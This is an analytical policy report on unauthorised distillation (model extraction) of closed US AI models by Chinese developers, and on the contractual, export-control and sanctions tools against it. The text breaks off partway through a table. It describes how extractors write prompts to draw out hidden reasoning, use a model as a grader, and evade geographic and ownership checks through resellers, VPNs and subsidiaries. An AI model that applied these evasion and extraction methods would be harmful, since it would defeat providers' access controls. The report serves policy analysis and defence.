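# Access limits, terms of service and export controls as tools against model extraction by foreign AI developers

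## What model extraction is and which rules can reach it

Model extraction is a way of copying the abilities of a closed AI model without its owner's permission. Someone sends the model questions in bulk, saves the answers and trains a different model on them. It became a US national policy issue in 2026. In February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI and Google published their own reports. In April, the White House science office accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, and a House committee advanced a bill to punish them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

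An extractor uses the same service as a paying customer and usually doesn't break into anything, which makes extraction hard for the law to address. Most of the rules under discussion were written for other purposes, such as keeping weapons technology away from hostile states or stopping hackers.

### How answers become training data

A language model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output is useful, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights, while the owner of a closed model keeps them on its own computers or those of a cloud company it trusts. Toner (2026) estimates in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes.

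Customers never receive that file. They type prompts into a chat page or, if they are building software, have their program send prompts over the internet through an API (application programming interface). The model runs on the provider's machines, and text comes back. The provider is sometimes a cloud company instead of the developer, so a request for Claude through Amazon's cloud service goes to Amazon.

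Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In the traditional version, the weaker "student" learned from the full set of probabilities that the "teacher" assigned to possible outputs (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). Customers of a closed model mostly get text, so the version relevant here is a cruder one in which a developer prompts the stronger model, saves its answers and uses the pairs of prompt and answer as training examples.

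Distillation is legitimate when the model's owner agrees to it. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash series, and OpenAI sells customers tools for distilling its models. Extraction here means distilling a closed model without its owner's permission, though the engineering can be identical. Other writers call this "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack", and their definitions differ. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, limits the term to large-scale work for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction. That excludes American companies that distil one another's models without permission. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and added that AI companies generally do this.

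*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides model extraction into three phases: writing the queries, recording the responses and training the new model, called a surrogate.

Extractors write queries that target the skills they lack. A single prompt can look innocent. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, which any business customer might want. The request becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

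Answers that include the model's reasoning are the most useful to extractors. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they give a final answer. Developers often hide these steps from customers because they are so useful for training other models, but extractors try to get them anyway. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* describes prompts that instruct the model to spell out its reasoning on hard science problems. It also describes a less direct method, in which the extractor asks the model to criticize and improve a piece of reasoning, then infers from the corrections how the model structures its own reasoning.

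Each prompt then goes into a dataset beside its answer. Zhao and colleagues write the target model as M, a prompt as x and the answer as y = M(x). After N queries the extractor holds N such pairs, and training looks for the surrogate M′ that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ L(M′(x), y), summed over all the pairs

L measures how far the surrogate's answer differs from M's recorded answer. The extractor adjusts the surrogate's weights until it answers the collected prompts much as M did. The formula does not use M's weights, so an extractor can imitate M even if the company keeps those weights perfectly secure. The practical limit is the query budget, which is the number of answers the extractor can afford or can obtain before someone closes the account.

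Developers filter the data they collect before training on it, because raw data contains duplicates, mistakes and junk. A strong closed model is also good at filtering. CNAS counts data cleaning as a distinct form of extraction, in which the extractor has the model remove bad material, including subtle reasoning errors, from data that may have come from another source.

The developer seldom trains the new model from scratch. It can take a model that has already been through pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across much of the public internet, and train it further on the collected pairs. This second step, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate the examples it is given.

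An extractor can also use a closed model to grade its own model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, receives a reward when an attempt succeeds, and over many rounds shifts towards the strategies that earned rewards. This requires a way to judge which attempts succeeded. CNAS contrasts arithmetic, where a trivial check is enough, with converting a whole codebase into another programming language with every feature intact, where only a very capable judge can tell whether the result is right. The extractor therefore sends its model's attempts to the closed model, asks it to score them against a rubric, and uses the scores as rewards. Anthropic reported finding such grading tasks in traffic it traced to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The extractor's model may never see a solution written by the closed model, so calling this copying considerably stretches the everyday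 meaning of the word.

It is uncertain how much developers gain from extraction. The Frontier Model Forum says the result depends partly on how many answers they obtain and how much computing power they have for training. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, which favours government intervention, concedes that a teacher model's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned and do not always improve the student. Toner thinks that extraction lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of its work, and that the public evidence does not show how much of China's progress comes from it.

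### Why this is not theft of the weights

A thief who copies the weights file has the model itself. Toner points out that the thief gets it without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars spent on training. An extractor gets a different model, with its own weights, that resembles the original on the skills the prompts covered. Recovering all the weights from a model's answers is impractical when there are billions of them, according to Zhao and colleagues, though researchers have recovered some components. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the White House's April memorandum describes extracted models as similar products at a lower price, without the full capabilities of the originals.

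The distinction between extracting a model and stealing its weights matters for defence, because extraction bypasses the cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes on which US companies have spent heavily to protect their weights. It also matters for the law. IAPS calls extraction intellectual-property theft at scale. Sokhansanj rejects the word "theft" because the extractor generally sees only the kind of output that any legitimate account holder could see, and would aim policy at the false identities and evasion instead. Sokhansanj's narrower description seems more accurate on the facts as the companies have described them, but it does not make the conduct lawful.

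### Private rules

The first obstacle is the provider's terms of service, a contract in which every customer accepts limits on who may use the model and for what. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China (an "unsupported region", in industry terms) or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The big American providers also forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. Toner notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged that the campaigns they detected breached their terms.

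A company can enforce part of such a contract itself by refusing an application or closing an account. It can do the same to a proxy reseller, a business that resells access through accounts that hide the real user. To get money or a binding order, it has to go to court, where it may also be able to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. Sokhansanj thinks an ordinary breach of terms is unlikely to violate that act, but someone who returns under a false identity after the provider has cut them off might well violate it. Prosecutors can also bring cases under the act.

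### Public rules

The government's main instruments are export controls and sanctions. Both existed long before anyone worried about chatbots.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses, along with many purely civilian items. Their permanent statutory basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* sets out. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover all items in the United States, all items of US origin wherever they are, and some foreign-made products that contain controlled American parts or derive from specified American technology. They do not cover published information. An item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a licence, and most exports go out without one.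 A licence is required when a further rule applies, either because of what the item is and where it is going, or because of who will receive it and for what use.

These rules define "export" broadly. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information*, sending non-public data electronically to a recipient abroad can count as an export, and so can showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a deemed export.

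The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. One half handles licences and the other investigates violations. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* records about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, with an average wait of 62 days. The largest recent penalties were against American suppliers that had exported to organisations on the Entity List. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million in July 2025, and Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million in February 2026. Individuals can also go to prison. Three people charged in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China face up to 20 years if convicted.

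The Entity List is the BIS register of foreign companies, institutes, public bodies and individuals that exporters may not send specified items to without a licence. It began in February 1997 as a warning about buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes, and the grounds for listing have since widened. To list an organisation, the government needs reasonable cause to believe, based on ["specific and articulable facts"](#), that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

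 The Bureau of Industry and Security states that test in its listing notices.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides whom to add to or remove from the list. A listing does not freeze assets, but it can cover every item subject to the EAR. A supplier then needs a licence even for an ordinary product that it could otherwise ship freely to the same country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List*. Licence exceptions available for other exports almost never apply. The Bureau reports that it added 142 names in 2025 and granted only 16 new licences for listed companies between April and December of that year.

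The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 gives the President broad authority to regulate economic transactions after declaring a national emergency (Casey and Rennack, 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). The emergency must concern an unusual and extraordinary threat that arises wholly or largely abroad. The President can then block the property of named foreign persons, which freezes what they hold within US jurisdiction and bars Americans from dealing with them. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers the restrictions. An order can also be milder. CNAS has proposed one that would forbid American companies to supply AI services to named Chinese developers without freezing the developers' assets.

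The bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would explicitly apply these existing powers to model extraction. Under the process Just Security describes, the government would identify the organisations responsible, publish a list of them and decide whether to add them to the Entity List. The President could also choose to block their property.

### The gap between chips and answers

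American controls on AI began with hardware. Limits on advanced chips and the machines that make them restrict how much computing power a Chinese developer can assemble. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) traces the policy partly to concern that AI chips could help adversaries' militaries. The limits change with politics. BIS restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, and that December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip.

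Chips have to be shipped, but the answers of a model trained on thousands of them arrive as text from a service that sells them. A developer that cannot buy enough chips can therefore still obtain some of what those chips produced. CNAS adds that the developer also saves its own scarce computing power, because the data is generated on American machines. Hardware limits still constrain the developer, since training on the answers also takes chips, a point Anthropic uses to defend chip controls.

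Whether the EAR can cover a model's answers is disputed. According to CNAS, BIS has not treated use of a model through an API as an export of a controlled item. But American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that in 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

| Tool | Who acts | Against whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service and country limits | The AI company | Account holders and proxy resellers | Refusal of service, closed accounts |
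| Civil lawsuit | The AI company, through a court | Customers, resellers or labs | Damages or an order to stop |
| Prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Justice Department | People who evade access blocks, for instance with false credentials | Fines, prison |
| Export licence rules (EAR) | BIS; Justice Department in criminal cases | Anyone who exports or re-exports without a required licence | Civil penalties, criminal fines, prison |
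| Entity List | Interagency committee under Commerce | Named foreign organisations and individuals | Loss of specified US supplies unless BIS grants a licence |
| Sanctions under IEEPA | President and Treasury | Named foreign persons | Frozen property and a ban on dealings with Americans; civil and criminal penalties for violators |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (bill) | Executive branch | Organisations it finds responsible for extraction | Public naming, possible Entity List entry and frozen property |

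## Country and ownership limits set by American AI companies

An AI company's earliest chance to stop an extractor is when it decides who may open an account. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish lists of the places they serve, and all three forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also considered who owns a customer, so it can refuse a business in Singapore because its parent company is in China. Export law did not require the companies to set these limits.

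### Where the companies sell

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places from which customers may use its API. OpenAI publishes no separate list of exclusions, so any place not listed is unsupported. The list omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea but includes Taiwan. Google's list for its Gemini API omits the same five places but differs elsewhere. OpenAI supports Afghanistan and Myanmar, which Google does not, while Google supports Venezuela, which OpenAI does not. Both companies are subject to the same US export and sanctions laws, so at least some of these decisions must have other reasons, such as local law or commercial judgement.

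OpenAI did not always enforce its list strictly. Some developers in China used the API despite the restriction until June 2024, when OpenAI told them that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. Under its current policy, OpenAI may suspend or block an account for use outside the listed places or for offering access there. The ban on offering access matters because a proxy reseller may be based in a supported country.

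Google advises people in places missing from its published list to try Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. The list therefore covers only one way of buying Gemini, though Google may still refuse a customer in China who tries to buy it through Vertex AI.

Anthropic keeps a similar list under its Supported Regions Policy. When Russian outlets reported a new ban on Russian companies in November 2026, Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the latest list with the version from May and found them identical, with Russia and China missing from both.

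### The clause against competing models

Customers in supported countries still face limits on what they can do with the answers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern the API, forbid customers to resell the service or use it to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models. The terms also forbid helping anyone else do these things. The exception is training or resale that Anthropic has expressly approved.

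The same terms give customers ownership of Claude's outputs, even though customers promise not to train a rival model on them. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce that promise.

Anthropic's documents differ on how much training they forbid. The commercial terms forbid training competing models. The *Usage Policy*, which forms part of those terms, forbids customers to train any AI model on outputs without prior authorisation, and gives distillation as an example. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual subscribers, ban developing competing products, including training any AI model.

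Suppose an online shop has Claude label 10,000 customer emails as complaints or questions, then trains a small model on the labels to sort later emails cheaply. The commercial terms, read alone, seem to allow this because the small model would hardly compete with Claude. But the Usage Policy, read literally, requires the shop to ask permission. This broad wording helps Anthropic act against extractors, because Anthropic doesn't have to show that the resulting model competes with its own. It also puts many harmless customers technically in breach.

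Anthropic can suspend a customer's access immediately if it reasonably believes the customer has broken these rules. Ending the contract for a breach takes 30 days' notice, during which the customer can fix the problem, so suspension is more useful against someone copying answers in bulk.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

A company can get around country-based limits by opening an office abroad. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* cites the Financial Times on a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore used to get around controls and acquire US technology. Anthropic changed its terms in September 2025 in response to Chinese companies accessing Claude through foreign subsidiaries.

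Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company or organisation whose ownership makes it subject to control from an unsupported region, meaning one where Anthropic does not sell, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions.

Anthropic's main reason was that companies controlled by authoritarian states may be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever the people running them prefer. It argued that their subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications that end up serving hostile militaries, or distil it to advance their own AI development and compete globally with companies from the United States and its allies.

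The compulsion argument depends on what a state could force a company to do, so it applies to a Chinese-owned restaurant chain as much as to an AI lab. In effect, Anthropic treats every majority Chinese-owned company as state-linked, in the sense that the Chinese state can compel it. This presumption is broad, but it means Anthropic does not have to work out which customers have ties to an AI developer, which is hard to discover from outside.

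The rule's ownership test was new, but OpenAI had already blocked access from China the previous year. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overlooks that block when it describes the rule as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who specialises in the AI industry, called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*.

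An imaginary manufacturer shows how the test works. It has its headquarters in Shenzhen and owns a subsidiary in Singapore, which has stakes in two joint ventures with a Japanese partner.

| Company | Owners | Result under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary | Shenzhen parent 100% | Ineligible |
| 50% venture | Singapore subsidiary 50%, Japanese partner 50% | Below the threshold; ineligible only if the ownership structure still gives the Chinese side control |
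| 51% venture | Singapore subsidiary 51%, Japanese partner 49% | Ineligible |

A venture that is 51% owned by a Shenzhen parent would be ineligible even if its only office were in Tokyo. Holding the stake through Singapore would not change this, because the restriction also covers companies owned "indirectly."

The 50% venture is a harder case, because Anthropic's threshold is more than 50%. (BIS set the threshold at 50% or more in the ownership rule it issued for the Entity List later that month.) But Anthropic gave its threshold as one example of a wider rule about control, so it could reasonably refuse the venture if the Chinese side's shares carry a casting vote or the right to appoint the chief executive.

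Anthropic gave no formula for applying the limit to longer ownership chains. Suppose the 51% venture buys 60% of a software company. The Singapore subsidiary, and so the Shenzhen parent, then has an economic share of 0.51 × 0.60 = 30.6%, well under half. But the Chinese side controls the venture, which controls the software company, so tracing control down the chain makes the software company ineligible. Tracing control seems closer to what Anthropic meant, since its stated worry is control.

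Anthropic restated the rule in an update announced in October 2026 and effective from 12 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the restriction applies to any entity incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, and to any entity majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there. The 50% example in 2025 mentioned only companies as owners, so the reference to people closes a possible gap. Meduza adds that employees of a company registered in an unsupported region may not use Claude even when working in a supported one.

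Anthropic called the update a clarification. The Russian newspaper Kommersant described it as a tightening of the rules in *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), and linked it to Anthropic's planned stock-market listing and a wish to stop earning revenue from customers who break its regional policy. Neither Meduza nor EconoTimes mentions that motive, so it deserves some caution.

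### What a provider can check

A user's location is the easiest thing to check and to fake. Every device online has an IP address, a number that usually reveals the country it is connecting from. A virtual private network (VPN) hides that address by sending the device's traffic through a computer somewhere else. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reports that people in China already use VPNs to reach ChatGPT and Claude.

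Providers therefore ask for evidence that is harder to change than an IP address. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* explains that logging in to Claude's website requires such a number. Anthropic has also told customers whose cards were declined to check that the billing address is in a supported location and matches the card's country of origin. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that paying with a method from an unsupported country will get the user blocked. Someone in an unsupported country can pass all of these checks with a phone number and card from a supported one.

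Anthropic started checking identities in April 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that the company may ask for a government identity document and a selfie. Use from an unsupported area or signs of unauthorised resale can trigger a check. These checks make it harder for one person to open hundreds of accounts under invented names, but they provide much less evidence of where that person lives now or who employs them.

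AI companies can learn who owns a business customer mainly from its paperwork. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. The company could ask for a certificate of incorporation and a register of shareholders, which would be enough to identify the owner of the Shenzhen manufacturer's Singapore subsidiary.

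A check of ownership records would miss harder cases. A listed shareholder may be a nominee holding the shares for someone else, and a private agreement can give a minority investor a veto that isn't in any public record. Some offshore jurisdictions don't make shareholder registers public. Ownership also changes, so a company that passes the check may have a Chinese majority owner two months later. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers when it introduced the rule, according to Free Malaysia Today, and could hardly trace each one's owners by hand.

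None of these checks shows what customers do with a model's outputs. An eligible company that submits accurate documents can save the outputs and pass them to a lab in Beijing. Its contract forbids this, but the provider could not detect it from the company's corporate documents.

### Access through cloud platforms

Large businesses often buy AI models through a cloud company that already runs their other software. Amazon offers Claude on its Bedrock platform, and Google offers it on Vertex AI. Anthropic intends its limits to apply there too. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Vertex AI forbid customers to train competing models and restrict use to supported countries, and its terms for Bedrock used the same wording. The current Usage Policy covers customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and The Decoder reports that the ownership rule does too.

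Enforcement is harder than it appears from the contracts. The cloud company normally opens the account and sends the bill, so it holds the address, payment details and any corporate documents, and Anthropic depends on it to collect and act on that information. The cloud company may also have many customers with Chinese parent companies that are entitled to use its storage or databases, and it must refuse those customers only Anthropic's models.

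Reports from July 2026 suggest that some customers bypassed Anthropic's limits. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* says the Chinese companies Ant Financial and ByteDance allegedly used routes including overseas subsidiaries, VPNs and Microsoft's Azure cloud. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) attributes the underlying story to people who spoke to the Financial Times. Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by stepping up detection.

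Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required approval for outside services that connect users directly to its models, including model routers, which pass each request on to one of several companies' models. EconoTimes reports that the operators must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. This makes the businesses that deal with end users responsible for some of the checking, although they earn money from every request they pass along.

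### Company policy and the case against it

These limits go well beyond what US law required, since BIS, as CNAS noted, has not treated API use as a controlled export. Anthropic presented its ownership rule as a change to its own terms and a matter of principle, and in the same announcement urged the government to keep strong export controls. A separate clause in its commercial terms forbids customers to provide access where US export or sanctions rules prohibit it. The companies had less freedom over Iran and North Korea than over China, because US sanctions already restrict most business with those two countries. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic acted under a government order, disabling its most advanced models after a directive barred all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using them, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting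 foreign access* (2026).

A company that voluntarily adopts an ownership rule can lose business to competitors that don't. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", as Semafor reported. According to The Decoder, the executive expected some of the business to go to competitors. If a Chinese-owned company in Singapore switches from Claude to another strong American model, the rule would protect Claude from extraction in that case but do little for the wider national-security aim. It would do more if every American provider adopted it, but OpenAI's and Google's published lists cover only location, not ownership.

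Anthropic was willing to lose the money, which is some evidence that it took its security argument seriously. It was also protecting itself from future competitors, and the two motives are hard to separate.

Anthropic loses its influence over customers who switch to Chinese models. It monitors how people use Claude and can cut off someone who uses it for fraud or surveillance, but it can do nothing if the same person runs a Chinese model whose weights are free to download. In *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, Lo (2026) makes the related commercial argument that the government's June order cutting off non-Americans draws the world's attention to China's open alternatives. This argument applies less strongly to Anthropic's own rule, which is far narrower than the order and doesn't affect most foreign customers.

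Critics also say that blocking China pushes it to build its own models. Free Malaysia Today reports that ChatGPT's absence from China spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. That is plausible, but American policy isn't the only cause, because China officially blocks ChatGPT and Claude as well. Chinese developers would have had a large protected market at home even if OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted to sell there. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's rule is unlikely to have much effect inside China while good local models are available, but that could change if training on advanced chips that Chinese companies cannot buy far outgrows what domestic hardware allows.

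The limits also cause problems for ordinary users, though nobody has measured how much. OpenAI warns that customers may have trouble logging in while they travel in an unsupported country, and that the error can persist after they return home. Identity checks cause more serious trouble. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports that users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. Meduza's summary of Anthropic's rules mentions location, place of registration, employer and ownership, none of which a passport settles. It doesn't mention citizenship, so a Russian or Chinese citizen who lives in Germany and works for a German company should be eligible.

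One Chinese passport holder told EconoTimes they had passed a review on 31 October, then faced another on 12 November and lost their account. Others said they had passed and kept using Claude. The complaints come from the users themselves, some of whom may have been living in unsupported countries or using accounts from a reseller. By 12 November Anthropic had published no figures for identity checks or account closures, so outsiders cannot tell how many eligible people it has shut out.

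## How restricted labs obtained access and what they took

Since February 2026, American AI companies and the US government have publicly accused eight Chinese developers of extraction. Most of the traffic came through proxy resellers. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, which has described its evidence without publishing the underlying records.

### The February 2026 accusations

In 2024, Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek, a developer based in Hangzhou, taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

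OpenAI told the House select committee on competition with China in a memo on 12 February 2026 that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes a further claim that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. OpenAI had also detected newer methods designed to evade its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). There is little public evidence for these claims beyond OpenAI's own statements. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

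In its 23 February disclosure, Anthropic named two more labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and broke down the total of more than 16 million exchanges by lab for all three.

| Lab | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | How Anthropic identified the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
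| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with software tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Request metadata, technical infrastructure and timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three labs, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths. The roughly 24,000 accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which one busy programmer could produce, so volume alone would not have exposed most of them.

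Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted examples for training its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

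Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. It also said it was publishing the post to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake. But the post contains no logs or account identifiers, and Anthropic did not name the researchers or the other companies. There is good reason to withhold some of these details, since publishing them would show extractors which mistakes gave them away. Without them, though, outsiders can judge only whether Anthropic's methods sound reasonable.

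### What the resellers do

A proxy reseller's accounts appear to belong to customers in a supported country such as Singapore, but the actual user may be in Shanghai. In China these services are known as "transfer stations". One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. When one account was closed, another soon replaced it.

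Most of the resellers' customers are probably not AI labs. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists students, professors, software developers and hobbyists as customers, some of whom pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they share one subscription among several users. They also sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese model developers.

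This trade in records lets a lab obtain training data without sending any prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the Chinese company SenseTime used transcripts of conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. The people in those conversations had reached Claude through intermediaries that logged what they wrote, so closing SenseTime's own accounts would not have cut off the supply.

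Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax set it up to collect training data. Anthropic may be right, but the choice of products is weak evidence, because a Chinese reseller has an ordinary commercial reason to specialise in models its customers can't buy directly.

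Resellers also make it harder to tell which lab is responsible. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too. Even after identifying a fraudulent account, an investigator has to use the prompts' content or metadata to work out who sent each batch.

### Alibaba, Moonshot and the White House

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, issued the office's memorandum on extraction. He argued that the abilities of extracted models might not last as companies got better at detecting extraction, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise extraction with foreign governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three labs in Anthropic's February post, according to TechRadar's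 *Extraction and distillation*.

In late June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen models. Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That was more exchanges than all three labs in the February disclosure combined. "Affiliated" could mean the operators were employees or contractors.

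Kratsios made a more specific accusation on 22 July, six days after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. He wrote on X that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch quickly between methods of access. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew this, and that Moonshot did not reply to a request for comment before publication.

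Anthropic's September report covers the same period but does little to support the claim about Fable. It describes a large Moonshot campaign aimed at Opus, a different class of Claude model. It says that only one extraction case involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by another lab, Zhipu. Kratsios may have relied on other sources, such as intelligence or someone with knowledge of Moonshot, because Anthropic's own traffic records would be unlikely to show how a platform inside the company worked. The public evidence that Moonshot extracted from Claude is much stronger than the public evidence that it extracted from Fable in particular.

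China's Ministry of Commerce replied that Washington had ignored the "extremely short interval" between the American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET). That point is fair for most of K3's training, since a developer can't pre-train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters in a few weeks. It is weaker for late fine-tuning on Fable's answers, which takes much less time. MiniMax's quick switch in February suggests that a lab with a collection system already running can start collecting from a new model almost at once.

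### The September advisory

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the widest accusation on 8 September. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). It said the six had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

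The agencies went further than Anthropic by calling extraction the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is shaky, because a lab can collect an enormous amount of data and still owe most of its model's ability to its own pre-training and research. The agencies also said DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the true cost of the extracted data.

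For each company, the advisory gives approximate dates, the American models it used and the skills it sought. StepFun, which Anthropic's reports do not mention, allegedly used several Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to make its Step 4 model better at coding and at carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Alibaba's alleged targets included software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation. The accusation is therefore much more specific than the April memorandum, but the agencies did not publish the records or intelligence behind these details.

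The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither could have contributed to the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, or they may have got the dates wrong.

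The list for Moonshot wrongly includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download and use. Training on its outputs doesn't require access to a closed service and isn't extraction as defined here. These mistakes don't undermine the main accusation, for which Anthropic gives separate evidence, but they are a reason not to treat every entry in the advisory as established.

### Anthropic's September and October reports

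Anthropic's September report attributed campaigns since February to seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them. Each daily average below is the total divided by the length of the period.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
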